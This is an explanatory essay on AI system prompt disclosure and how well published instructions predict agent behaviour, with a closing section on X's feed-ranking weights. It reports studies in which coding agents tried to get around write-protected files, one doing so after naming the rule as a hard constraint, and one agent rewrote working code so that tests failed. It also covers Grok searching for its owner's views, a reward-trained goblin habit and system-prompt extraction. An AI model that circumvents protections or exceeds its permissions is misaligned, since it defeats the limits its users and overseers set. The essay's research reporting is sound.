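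The gap can mislead even a careful reader. Claude has a tool for ending abusive conversations. The published prompt for Fable 5 contained rules for using it, but the one for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise each change to the prompts, and its summary described the old procedure as replaced by new text. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model gave detailed rules and described them as part of a separate block that the harness adds when the feature is on. If that answer is right, the rules still exist in text that Anthropic doesn't publish.

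Open-source agents disclose more, because the harness can't run without its prompts and tool descriptions. Mistral Vibe keeps its main prompts in separate text files that anyone can open. Codex's repository contains what looks like the whole system prompt for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. Even then, the company that serves the model can add text. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface, without supplying it, and got the right answer. Willison then added a system prompt asking for French and got the correct date in French, so the date had evidently been added upstream. In Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's server controls the system message, so OpenAI could add text there too.

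In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide from UCSF, lists OpenAI's general rules for model behaviour as the company's main document on the subject, followed by release notes that clarify them and then leaked and third-party texts. Publication also varies between products from the same company. OpenAI publishes the prompt for Codex but not for ChatGPT, while Anthropic publishes the prompt for its chatbot but not for Claude Code. Users who want to know an agent's instructions therefore need to check what is published for that particular agent.

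### How xAI came to publish Grok's prompts

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing prompts after two embarrassing edits in early 2025. In February, users reported that Grok 3 had instructions not to name certain public figures as leading spreaders of misinformation, an episode that prompted Katz, in *The Hidden Impact of System Prompts in AI Interactions*, to write about the influence of hidden instructions. xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. In the same post, since deleted, Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

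In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies on X to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub from then on, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. One of the published instructions was for Grok to be "extremely skeptical".

If xAI left its prompts unprotected, users could already obtain them in February. A public repository adds a dated history of when each line was added or removed. That history is only as reliable as xAI's record-keeping. In July 2025, after xAI blamed another incident on prompt text that had never been in the repository, Willison described the record-keeping as a manual process that was inadequate.

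The Future of Life Institute's inventory of the repository lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds for outside developers, but it has no entry for tool descriptions. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org* describes the files as templates, so the harness must fill in some of the text before the model reads it. xAI's description of the repository mentions the chat assistant and the bot, but not a coding agent.

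### The prompts that get out anyway

Unpublished prompts also reach the public. In May 2026 the Washington Post ran an article by Kevin Schaul on prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland, had collected from the most popular chatbots. The prompts ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek news report on the article. Most of the rules concerned the chatbot's personality or the company's policies. ChatGPT, for instance, was never to use the phrase "If you want". The Post also let readers edit a system prompt and see how the answers changed, according to RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026).

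Johnson's collection is a useful check on what companies publish. One rule collected from Claude forbade it to reproduce song lyrics, even a single verse. In September, Willison found a long new passage on lyrics in the published prompt, and suspected a link to a lawsuit by two music publishers that had made the news within days of it. If Johnson's text is accurate, Claude had been under a ban since at least May, most likely in one of the unpublished blocks, so the lawsuit could explain the longer wording but not the ban. Someone who read only Anthropic's pages would then have dated the policy months too late.

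*Who Controls the Conversation* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) examined 1,309 real system prompts and asked users for their views. RC Trust, where Neumann works, reports that 89% of the participants wanted more transparency about the prompts and 79% wanted some control over them.

### The rule about goblins

In the best-known line from any of these prompts, OpenAI instructs Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. A reader could infer that the model had probably been talking about goblins too much, but the prompt doesn't explain why a coding agent would talk about them at all.

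OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained its models to adopt by rewarding playful answers. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the answers with those words earned higher rewards in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

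The habit then appeared in answers to people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks later training strengthened the habit by reusing some of the model's own answers that mentioned goblins as examples. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tried the new model in Codex and saw more mentions of goblins, OpenAI added the rule as a patch.

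OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared, so the evidence that the reward caused them is circumstantial. But the explanation fits the details of the rule well. The rule includes raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons because OpenAI found that the model overused them too. It omits frogs, and OpenAI had concluded that most of the model's mentions of frogs were legitimate.

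Having the Nerdy prompt as well would not have solved the puzzle. The passages that OpenAI quotes call for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world, but don't mention creatures. OpenAI needed its training data, reward scores and usage statistics to find the cause, and none of these are part of the agent that a user runs.

Disclosure gave Codex users some control. OpenAI's article includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin line, which works because the instructions are in a file on the user's machine.

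Other lines in a prompt include the reason they are there. Claude Opus 5's published prompt had a notice about US export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, after Opus 5's training data ended. According to its text, the notice is Claude's only source of information about these events. If Claude mentions the suspension without having searched the web, a reader of the prompt can be quite confident that the information came from the notice.

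### Asking an agent for its prompt

A product displays its prompt by using ordinary code to copy a file to the screen. If a user instead asks the agent for its prompt, the model writes an answer that may be complete, partial, paraphrased or invented.

Willison's notes on Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok, show how hard it can be to tell from a conversation alone whether a model is withholding its system prompt, or whether the prompt text it produces is its own. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt and it refused. When asked whether it had instructions to refuse, it replied that it did. This looked like a reversal of xAI's policy, but Willison soon added two other possibilities. The screen might have failed to display a prompt that contained formatting marks. And where Grok 4 Heavy did produce some prompt text, it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt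 by searching the web.

Willison tried several ways of extracting the system prompt from ChatGPT's study mode, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably real. This agreement makes it unlikely that the model invented the text. It is weaker evidence that the text is complete, since a model might leave out the same paragraph every time.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules allow their models to keep some instructions private from users. OpenAI trains its models on the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. In one example, a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away full solutions, and a student demands one. The recommended reply starts on the problem and asks the student for the next step, without mentioning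 any instruction. The Spec lets a model keep private instructions from users but also has a rule headed "Do not lie". Anthropic's constitution, a similar document from January 2026, lets Claude decline to share a system prompt but says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to.

Under rules like these, a user who asks for the prompt and gets a refusal can conclude that there is something to withhold, but can't tell whether it is a trade secret, a list of banned phrases or an instruction to favour the developer's products. Displaying the text would let the user see which it is without relying on the model's honesty.

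### Shorter prompts and more settings

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The old prompt instructed the model to write no code comments by default and allowed "one short line max". Anthropic had found that this was sometimes wrong, for example when a user wanted full documentation. The new prompt instructs the model to write code that reads like the code around it, with a similar amount of commenting.

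The change probably improves the comments but makes the prompt less informative. A reader of the old rule could expect comments of one line or none. To predict the comments under the new rule, they would have to look at the project and guess how the model will judge its style. Developers can also replace a written rule by training the model to behave in the desired way, in which case publishing the prompt no longer reveals the rule.

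Coding evaluations can't show that the agent behaves the same in other respects, as the rates of overeager behavior reported by Qu and colleagues made clear. Anthropic says it once gave Claude Code especially strong guidance to avoid worst cases such as deleting files, and an unchanged coding score gives little reassurance that the agent won't delete them.

Some of the text missing from the system prompt has only moved. Instructions for verifying work and reviewing code went into skills, and instructions for using tools went into the tool descriptions. A developer that published only the shorter prompt would disclose less than before, even if the model still received many of the same words.

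Examples are also disappearing from system prompts. The Claude Code team no longer recommends them for its recent models, as Willison learned in a public conversation with the team. This is a loss for readers, because an example can make a vague rule clear. Claude's chat prompt still has some. In one added in September, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude is meant to recognise the character as Sonic, decline to draw him and offer a skateboarding axolotl. The example shows that the copyright rule applies even to a child's birthday banner, which few readers would have guessed from a general rule.

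While Anthropic was cutting its own prompt, its employees were writing more instructions for their agents. *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a company report in which the number of written standing instructions rose from a few hundred to 8,500 in the year to July 2026. The report doesn't include the instructions themselves. If other companies do the same, more of the text an agent reads will come from the user's employer, and a developer could publish its entire prompt without disclosing any of that text.

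Other rules about behaviour are moving from prompts into configuration, the settings that the program reads. Barbaste and colleagues found this shift when they compared eight harnesses with their own versions from three months earlier. It can make an agent easier to predict, because the harness enforces its settings. But settings differ between machines, and some harnesses now let a company's administrators manage them centrally. An employee who wants to know whether the agent can delete files has to check the settings on their own laptop, because the developer's published defaults may not apply.

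## How well a disclosed instruction predicts behaviour

Someone who finds the line "Keep your replies short (1–2 sentences)" in an agent's system prompt will expect short replies, and anyone with enough of the agent's conversations can test that prediction by counting sentences. A prediction based on an instruction to ask "gently challenging" questions is harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as a challenge and then look for challenges in thousands of messages. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) tested both instructions on an agent that had them in its prompt.

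### Auditing an agent against its prompt

In 2025, the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, led young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. In this randomised trial, other participants answered nearly the same questions in a plain survey. The trial ran twice, first with students and then with a national sample. The students found the agent repetitive, so the trial team rewrote its system prompt before the national study. In all, 185 people exchanged 17,930 messages with the agent.

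Nepal and colleagues labelled every agent message for nine kinds of move, such as advice, open questions and validation (praise, approval or reassurance). A message counted as a challenge if it introduced a doubt or counterpoint that the participant had not raised. Two people independently labelled the same 200 messages, half of them the agent's. The researchers then chose language models that could reproduce the labels both people agreed on, and used them to label the full set.

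| Behaviour | Instruction to students' agent | Result | Instruction to national agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Avoid long responses | 24% of replies within two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% within two sentences |
| Ending | Follow the script | 97% of sessions | Follow the script | 98% of sessions |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of turns | None | 8% of turns |
| Several questions at once | Ask only one at a time | 39% of turns | None | 42% of turns |
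| Validation | Only when necessary or appropriate | 84% of turns | Do not validate everything automatically | 52% of turns |
| Challenge | None | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |

A reader of the national prompt could have predicted the length of replies and the scripted ending fairly well. Most replies that broke the two-sentence limit had only three sentences. Predictions of length became less reliable as a conversation went on, with 82% of replies within the limit early in a session and 62% after the fifteenth turn.

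The instruction about validation predicted the agent's behaviour poorly. The agent validated in 51.7% of its turns. About two-fifths of those cases were brief openers such as "Great", but even without them the rate was roughly a third. It is debatable whether that breaks a rule against validating *everything* *automatically*. The stronger evidence is that the rate barely depended on what the participant had written. It stayed between 48% and 57% whether participants were exploring options, describing a hard day or typing fewer than ten words, and it reached 67% when they committed to something.

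The instruction to challenge seems to have had no effect. In the national study, 55% of participants were not challenged in any of their sessions. The challenge rate was almost the same for the students' agent, which had no such instruction (the two rates were 1.1% and 1.2%). That difference is not meaningful, because the two human coders often disagreed about which messages were challenges (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.34, where 1 is perfect). Both coders did find challenges to be very rare.

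Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check from its output, and none about its manner. The table supports a weaker version of this conclusion. The students' agent often broke the rule about asking one question at a time, which is easy to check, and only 7% of its sessions reached the required fifteen responses from the participant. But validation fell by 32 points after the team made the wording firmer. The participants also changed, so the wording may not explain the whole drop, but a rule about manner can have a large effect even when the agent is still far from obeying it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Nepal and colleagues offer their figures as a dated baseline for testing newer ones.

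### Why nobody noticed the missing challenges

A five-sentence reply clearly breaks a two-sentence limit, but a friendly reply without a challenge is consistent with the prompt, which did not require a challenge in every reply. A failure to challenge often enough can be detected only by counting challenges across many conversations, and each participant saw only their own.

The usual tests of instruction following would not have caught it either, since they cover only rules that a program can score. IFEval, a widely used test, leaves out instructions such as writing in a funny tone because there is no clear standard for checking them automatically. Nepal and colleagues expect the problem to persist in models after GPT-4o, because training also rewards what developers can score.

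They suggest writing rules that people can verify. "Do not be overly agreeable" could become a limit of one affirming clause per turn, and a second model could be used only to raise one counterpoint per session, with each one logged. They did not test these versions, which might also fail, but a reader would know how to check whether the system had followed them.

A reader can correctly predict an agent's behaviour from its prompt and still miss something important. The prompt for each activity directed the agent to get the participant to settle on something, such as a goal or a strategy. A reader would have expected the agent to ask for a choice, as it did, but probably not to ask again when the participant didn't make one. Participants didn't choose in 15.3% of the cases where they replied, and the agent almost always asked again. Those who received more of these requests ended the national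 study with more doubt about their careers, although their own indecision could explain both the requests and the doubt.

### Rules the agent would have followed anyway

Suppose a coding agent runs the project's tests before finishing in 90% of runs when its prompt doesn't mention tests, and in 95% when the prompt tells it to. The instruction predicts the behaviour very well, but it raises the rate by only five percentage points.

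In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models following a rule from models doing what they would have done anyway. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the system prompt, tool descriptions, skills, project files and user messages. They also ran tasks on nine models with a rule left out, to see what the models did by default. These runs established the default behaviour for 287 of the 642 rules in their library. The default labels for the other rules rest on earlier judgements or have no recorded origin.

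Depending on the model, agents followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules they had a chance to follow, and 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed the default. Every model followed the second group less often, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it only 62.1% of the time in a small sample. The gap itself seems real, since it grew to 13 points among verdicts based on a program alone.

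This matters because developers have little reason to write down what a model already does. OpenAI wrote its rule about goblins because GPT-5.5 kept mentioning them. The instructions that reveal most about how a developer wants to change a model are therefore likely to be among the less reliable predictors of its behaviour.

### One sentence that reversed most decisions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, measured how much a single sentence of instruction can change a coding agent's behaviour. They built 40 small Python projects in which the project instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. In one project, the file specified `print` for status messages while the code used Python's logging system. Each kind of convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a model's own preferences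 could not favour either source.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. The request didn't mention conventions. The harness loads the user's personal instruction file for every project. In half of the 320 runs, that file contained one extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

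Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code, a rise of 87.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 83.6 to 90.9.

Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. With the sentence, Codex never did this, and every test passed.

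Xu and Wu say the agents followed the file because of how text reaches the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take over an agent. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Xu and Wu never delivered the code as an instruction or the file as tool output, and an explicit rule about priority might well have worked whatever the cause.

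An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), found the same preference in all 39 trials. Agents followed the written standard even when it was the worse practice, such as storing money as decimal fractions when the existing code used whole cents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found that project files often record what a team intends rather than describe the existing code. When code broke a written rule, it had usually done so since before the rule was written. A reader of such a file may therefore learn more about what an agent will add to the project than about what is already there.

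### Which sentence matters?

Xu and Wu's 34-word sentence is a tiny part of the text that Claude Code gives its model. Its meaning is clear, so a reader could have guessed the direction of its effect, but the size would have been harder to guess. The instruction "Ask gently challenging questions" is just as clear, yet it had no measurable effect in Nepal and colleagues' study.

Emphatic wording does not reliably predict how often an agent will follow an instruction. Claude Code introduces the instruction files with a notice, partly in capitals, that they override any default behaviour. Codex has no such notice, yet it followed an outdated file in 93.9% of its choices, against 86.4% for Claude Code. A reader who saw only the notice could easily assume that it was the reason Claude Code obeyed the file.

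*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example of how wrong a guess about an instruction's effect can be. The prompt contained a problem about how long workers need to assemble a puzzle, a requirement to convert the answer into another unit, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated. The model gave the correct answer in all five samples, and deleting the last instruction changed none of them, even though that instruction looks decisive. Deleting the unit requirement changed all five answers. Deleting the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds changed only one, because the model then guessed small numbers and the correct answer happened to be 1.

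Long passages of instructions can also have little effect on behaviour. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on Claude Code agents that spent 30 hours on a virtual island. The researchers reran five agents without the file describing their persona and with a much simpler system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With only five agents, the test could have detected only a large effect.

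### When the user asks for something else

The predictions so far concern users who do not object to the system prompt. If a user asks for something the prompt forbids, the outcome also depends on which instruction the model prioritises. OpenAI trains its models to prioritise system instructions, followed by those from the developer, the user and tools.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. In a simple case, the system prompt bans a word and the user asks the model to say it. On average, models followed the system prompt's rule in 84.6% of conflicts, compared with a 96.6% success rate when the user's request was compatible with the rule. GPT 5.4 followed the rule in 98.3% of conflicts, and a Qwen 3 model did so in 60.4%.

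The type of rule made a large difference too:

| Rule in the system prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Discuss only permitted topics | 97.1% |
| Do not use certain arguments or targets with a tool | 91.5% |
| Do not call one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Do not call any tool except those permitted | 70.4% |
| Keep specified details when reporting a record | 68.7% |
| Do not call any tool | 53.2% |

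The broadest ban on tools was the least reliable, so a user who reads "do not call any tools" in a prompt has reason to look for a permission check that enforces it.

Compliance also depended on how the rule was worded. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses that strengthened the rule, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance across 99 conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Two developers could therefore publish essentially the same rule and get compliance rates about 15 percentage points apart.

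Different models can also respond differently to the same system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, vocabulary and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, others favoured the user, and for a third group it made no difference which of the two gave an instruction. Training can make a published prompt a better predictor of behaviour without any change to its wording. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes extra training on simple conflicts that raised GPT-5 Mini's score on an internal test of system–user conflicts from 0.84 to 0.95.

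Huang and colleagues ran a smaller test on coding agents, in which system prompts, project files and user messages tied for first place, ahead of tool descriptions and skills. This result fits poorly with the clear advantage McCauley and colleagues found for system prompts, but it deserves less weight because the test covered four artificial conflicts and nine older models, and only six of those models individually showed the full ordering.

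### Behaviour with no instruction behind it

In July 2025, users of xAI's new model Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes similar searches when Grok was asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when it was asked about the best type of mango.

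A reader of Grok's system prompt would have predicted almost the opposite of its searches for Musk's views. It was natural to suspect the prompt, and the Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quotes an outside AI specialist who said that changes to system prompts had caused such behaviour in the past. But when Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and its search tool's instructions, neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders".

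Willison guessed that Grok associated itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, and so looked to Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. Changing "Who do you support" to "Who should one support" produced a long comparison of both sides, which fits the guess. But this is weak evidence, because results could also differ when the wording stayed the same. In another user's session, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

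Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's model, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". The Decoder (2025) had already reported that an updated prompt included a note that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI later added "even when asked" to a related instruction not to search for outside descriptions of Grok.

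The evidence is not conclusive, because the prompt text came from the model itself and xAI's public record of its prompts had gaps that month. Still, the company's account and its plan to fix the model both indicate that the behaviour came from training. A careful reader of the original prompt would have had no warning of it. The revised prompt revealed more about the problem, because xAI had added a line to stop the behaviour.

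### Turning a published prompt into an experiment

Someone could test whether xAI's new line worked by putting the same questions to Grok many times with the line and many times without it. This is called an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how the system's behaviour changes. Disclosure provides the copy of the text that the experimenter needs to do this.

OpenAI provides a command for running Codex without the goblin rule. A user could run an ablation by giving Codex the same tasks with and without the rule and counting how often it mentions goblins in each case.

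The numbers in this example are invented. The folder-tidying agent's system prompt contains the line "Do not change files the user has not mentioned." An experimenter runs the agent 200 times with the line and 200 times without it, each time on a fresh copy of the same folder, and counts the runs in which it changes a file the user has not mentioned.

```
With the line:      6 of 200  =  3%
Without the line:  34 of 200  = 17%
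Difference:                     14 points

Standard error = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 200) = 0.029
95% interval   = 14 ± 1.96 × 2.9  = about 8 to 20 points
```

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the experimenter repeated the test. The interval lies well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. The line prevents about 14 oversteps in every 100 runs, though the true figure could be as low as 8 or as high as 20. Even with the line, 3% of runs overstep.

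With 20 runs on each side, the experimenter might see one overstep with the line and three without it. The difference would be 10 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −8 to 28, so the line could reduce oversteps, have no effect or increase them. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many runs.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how a written rule affects what coding agents do. They had a language model continue 100 recorded coding sessions, playing both the user and the tools, until the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. Without a written rule, each of the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a project instruction that prohibited editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra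 and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to get around the protection in any session. Kimi K3 still tried in 13, and in one of them it described the rule as a hard constraint before looking for a way around it.

### When the behaviour never appears

GPT-5.6 Terra's result of 0 in 100 does not prove that the rate is zero. If an agent oversteps with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no oversteps in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the solution to

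(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 3%, and after 200 it could be as high as 1.5%. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand. The approximation is rough for very small samples, but the exact formula still applies. In the puzzle example, where deleting an instruction changed none of five answers, the exact formula shows that the true rate of change could have been as high as 45%.

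The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test. A thousand runs without a failure on folders of holiday photos give little assurance about a folder containing the only copy of someone's passwords.

### What a fair test needs

The experimenter needs the exact text of the instruction, because testing a paraphrase means testing a different instruction. McCauley and colleagues' strengthened rules show how much difference a few clauses can make. The model, tools and settings must also stay the same, and Kimi K3's 13 sessions show why the model matters. Because the parts of an agent interact, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one component at a time, running both versions on the same tasks and treating the result as valid only for that configuration. The user's message must stay fixed too, since removing a statement of consent from it raised the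 rate of overeager runs in Qu and colleagues' experiment. Many runs are needed because runs with identical setups can end differently.

Deleting a line also shortens the context, which can affect the result by itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested whether instructions in a coding agent's stored records were hurting its work. Deleting the suspect lines led to an average of 0.60 more successful runs out of four per case, while deleting the same number of other randomly chosen lines led to 0.48 more. Without that comparison, nearly all of the improvement would have seemed to come from removing the suspect lines in particular.

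One remedy is to replace the line with neutral text of the same length. *Beyond Recall* (2026) did this with single sentences from descriptions of people that a model used to personalise its answers. In 16 cases, replacing the sentence that seemed most responsible for a good answer made no clear difference to the score. The descriptions as a whole did affect the answers, so other sentences may have made the same point. An experimenter who finds that replacing one line has no effect should therefore replace all the lines on the subject together before concluding that they do nothing.

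Users of an open-source agent can run all of these tests themselves. Users of Claude's chat app could send its published system prompt to the same model through Anthropic's API, but the app's tool descriptions are unpublished, so they would be testing their own reconstruction of the app.

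## Ranking rules and robot control programs

A computer carries out a ranking formula or a robot's control program exactly as written. If an agent's decisions come from such a rule, anyone who has the rule and its inputs can work out the decisions on paper. A system prompt gives only a rough forecast of what an agent will do, even when the instructions are clear, because a model has to interpret them.

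X (formerly Twitter) has published more of its ranking rules than any other large platform. Its "For You" feed picks a few items from a very large number, as ranking does inside a search agent, though the feed isn't an agent itself because it doesn't carry out tasks for a user.

### Ranking two posts by hand

Twitter released its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains the formula at its core. For every post that might appear in a user's feed, trained models estimate the probability p that this user will react in each of several ways. The program multiplies each probability by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

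score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. (These weights are ten or so settings that people chose, unlike the learned weights inside a model.)

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 2023 weights, and the table below shows six of them. The probabilities are invented. Post A is a photo by a wildlife photographer the user follows, and post B is a stranger's provocative remark about politics.

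| Predicted reaction | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 3% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

```
A = 0.100 + 0.030 + 0.135 + 0.075 − 0.074 − 0.037 = 0.23
B = 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.810 + 0.375 − 0.444 − 0.185 = 0.59
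```

Post B ranks first, even though the user is five times as likely to like post A. The calculation shows that this is because the chance of a reply adds 0.81 to B's score, while the chance of a like adds only 0.02.

However, the result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the chance of negative feedback on B were 1.1% instead of 0.6%, its score would drop to 0.22 and A would rank first. A neural network, called the "heavy ranker" in X's *the algorithm*, produces these probabilities. Twitter did not release the trained network or the data behind it. Releasing them would have violated users' privacy. It did release the code for training such a network, and suggested trying it on simulated data. That would produce a working ranker, but probably not Twitter's predictions. Narayanan notes that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than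 two models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

Even the ten published weights weren't in the code. Twitter adjusted them often, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them in a separate file. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, points out that the code gives the weight for a reply that the author engages with as a placeholder of 0.0, with a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000. Someone with only the code could not have told whether such a reply helped or hurt a post.

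Twitter soon replaced its first list of weights, explaining that those weights dated from before Elon Musk bought the company. Three years later, Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) still gave the old value of a reply, 27 retweets, which is twice the revised figure.

Looking at the weights alone can also mislead a reader. Twitter's code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, in a rule separate from the list of weights. Landian News noticed that the list had no weight for subscribers and took this as a sign that Twitter would soon recommend only their posts. If the photographer had been a subscriber, the rule would have raised post A's score to between 0.46 and 0.92, possibly putting it ahead of B. The Knight First Amendment Institute article warns that doubling a score does not double the number of people who see a post,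 because the effect depends on the user, the competing posts and how people react over time.

### What X released in 2026

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new version of the algorithm within a week and update it monthly after that, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The 2023 system relied on many *features*, inputs that engineers had selected or calculated by hand. The new code instead gives the user's history of likes, replies and other reactions to a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) states that the company removed "every single hand-engineered feature".

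X's ranking formula already used predicted probabilities in 2023, so one researcher was mistaken in telling Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one uses predictions. The new system differs by doing more of the ranking inside the network. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions were moving out of the view of even X's own engineers.

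Removing features can also remove evidence of favouritism. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann recalls that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. The 2023 code did label such posts, although Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics. Readers could at least find the labels and ask about them, but if a transformer learns to favour someone's posts, no line of code will reveal it.

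The January release also left out the weights, "for security reasons", as well as the trained model and its data. In May, X added a small trained two-layer model so that anyone could run the whole process, from finding posts to ranking them. Its predictions differ from those of the much larger model that ranks real feeds.

On August 13 X published the working weights, along with its rules for hiding posts and the code that trains and runs its production model. The Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of the values. A like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply's weight has fallen to 5. Sharing a post by copying its link has a weight of 20, marking it "Not interested" has −43.2, and reporting it has −234.

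These weights reverse the order of the two example posts. The calculation uses the same invented probabilities and leaves out replies that the author engages with, since Antipov gives no weight for them:

```
A = 0.100 + 0.030 + 0.050 − 0.043 − 0.023 =  0.11
B = 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.300 − 0.259 − 0.117 = −0.05
```

The political remark has fallen from first place to a negative score, mainly because X now gives a reply less than half its former weight. Publishing the weights lets people see how a policy change affects the score for any given set of predictions. It also reveals exceptions. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, identifies a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the poster and the reader follow each other. With that bonus, post B would score 0.85.

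### What readers got right and wrong

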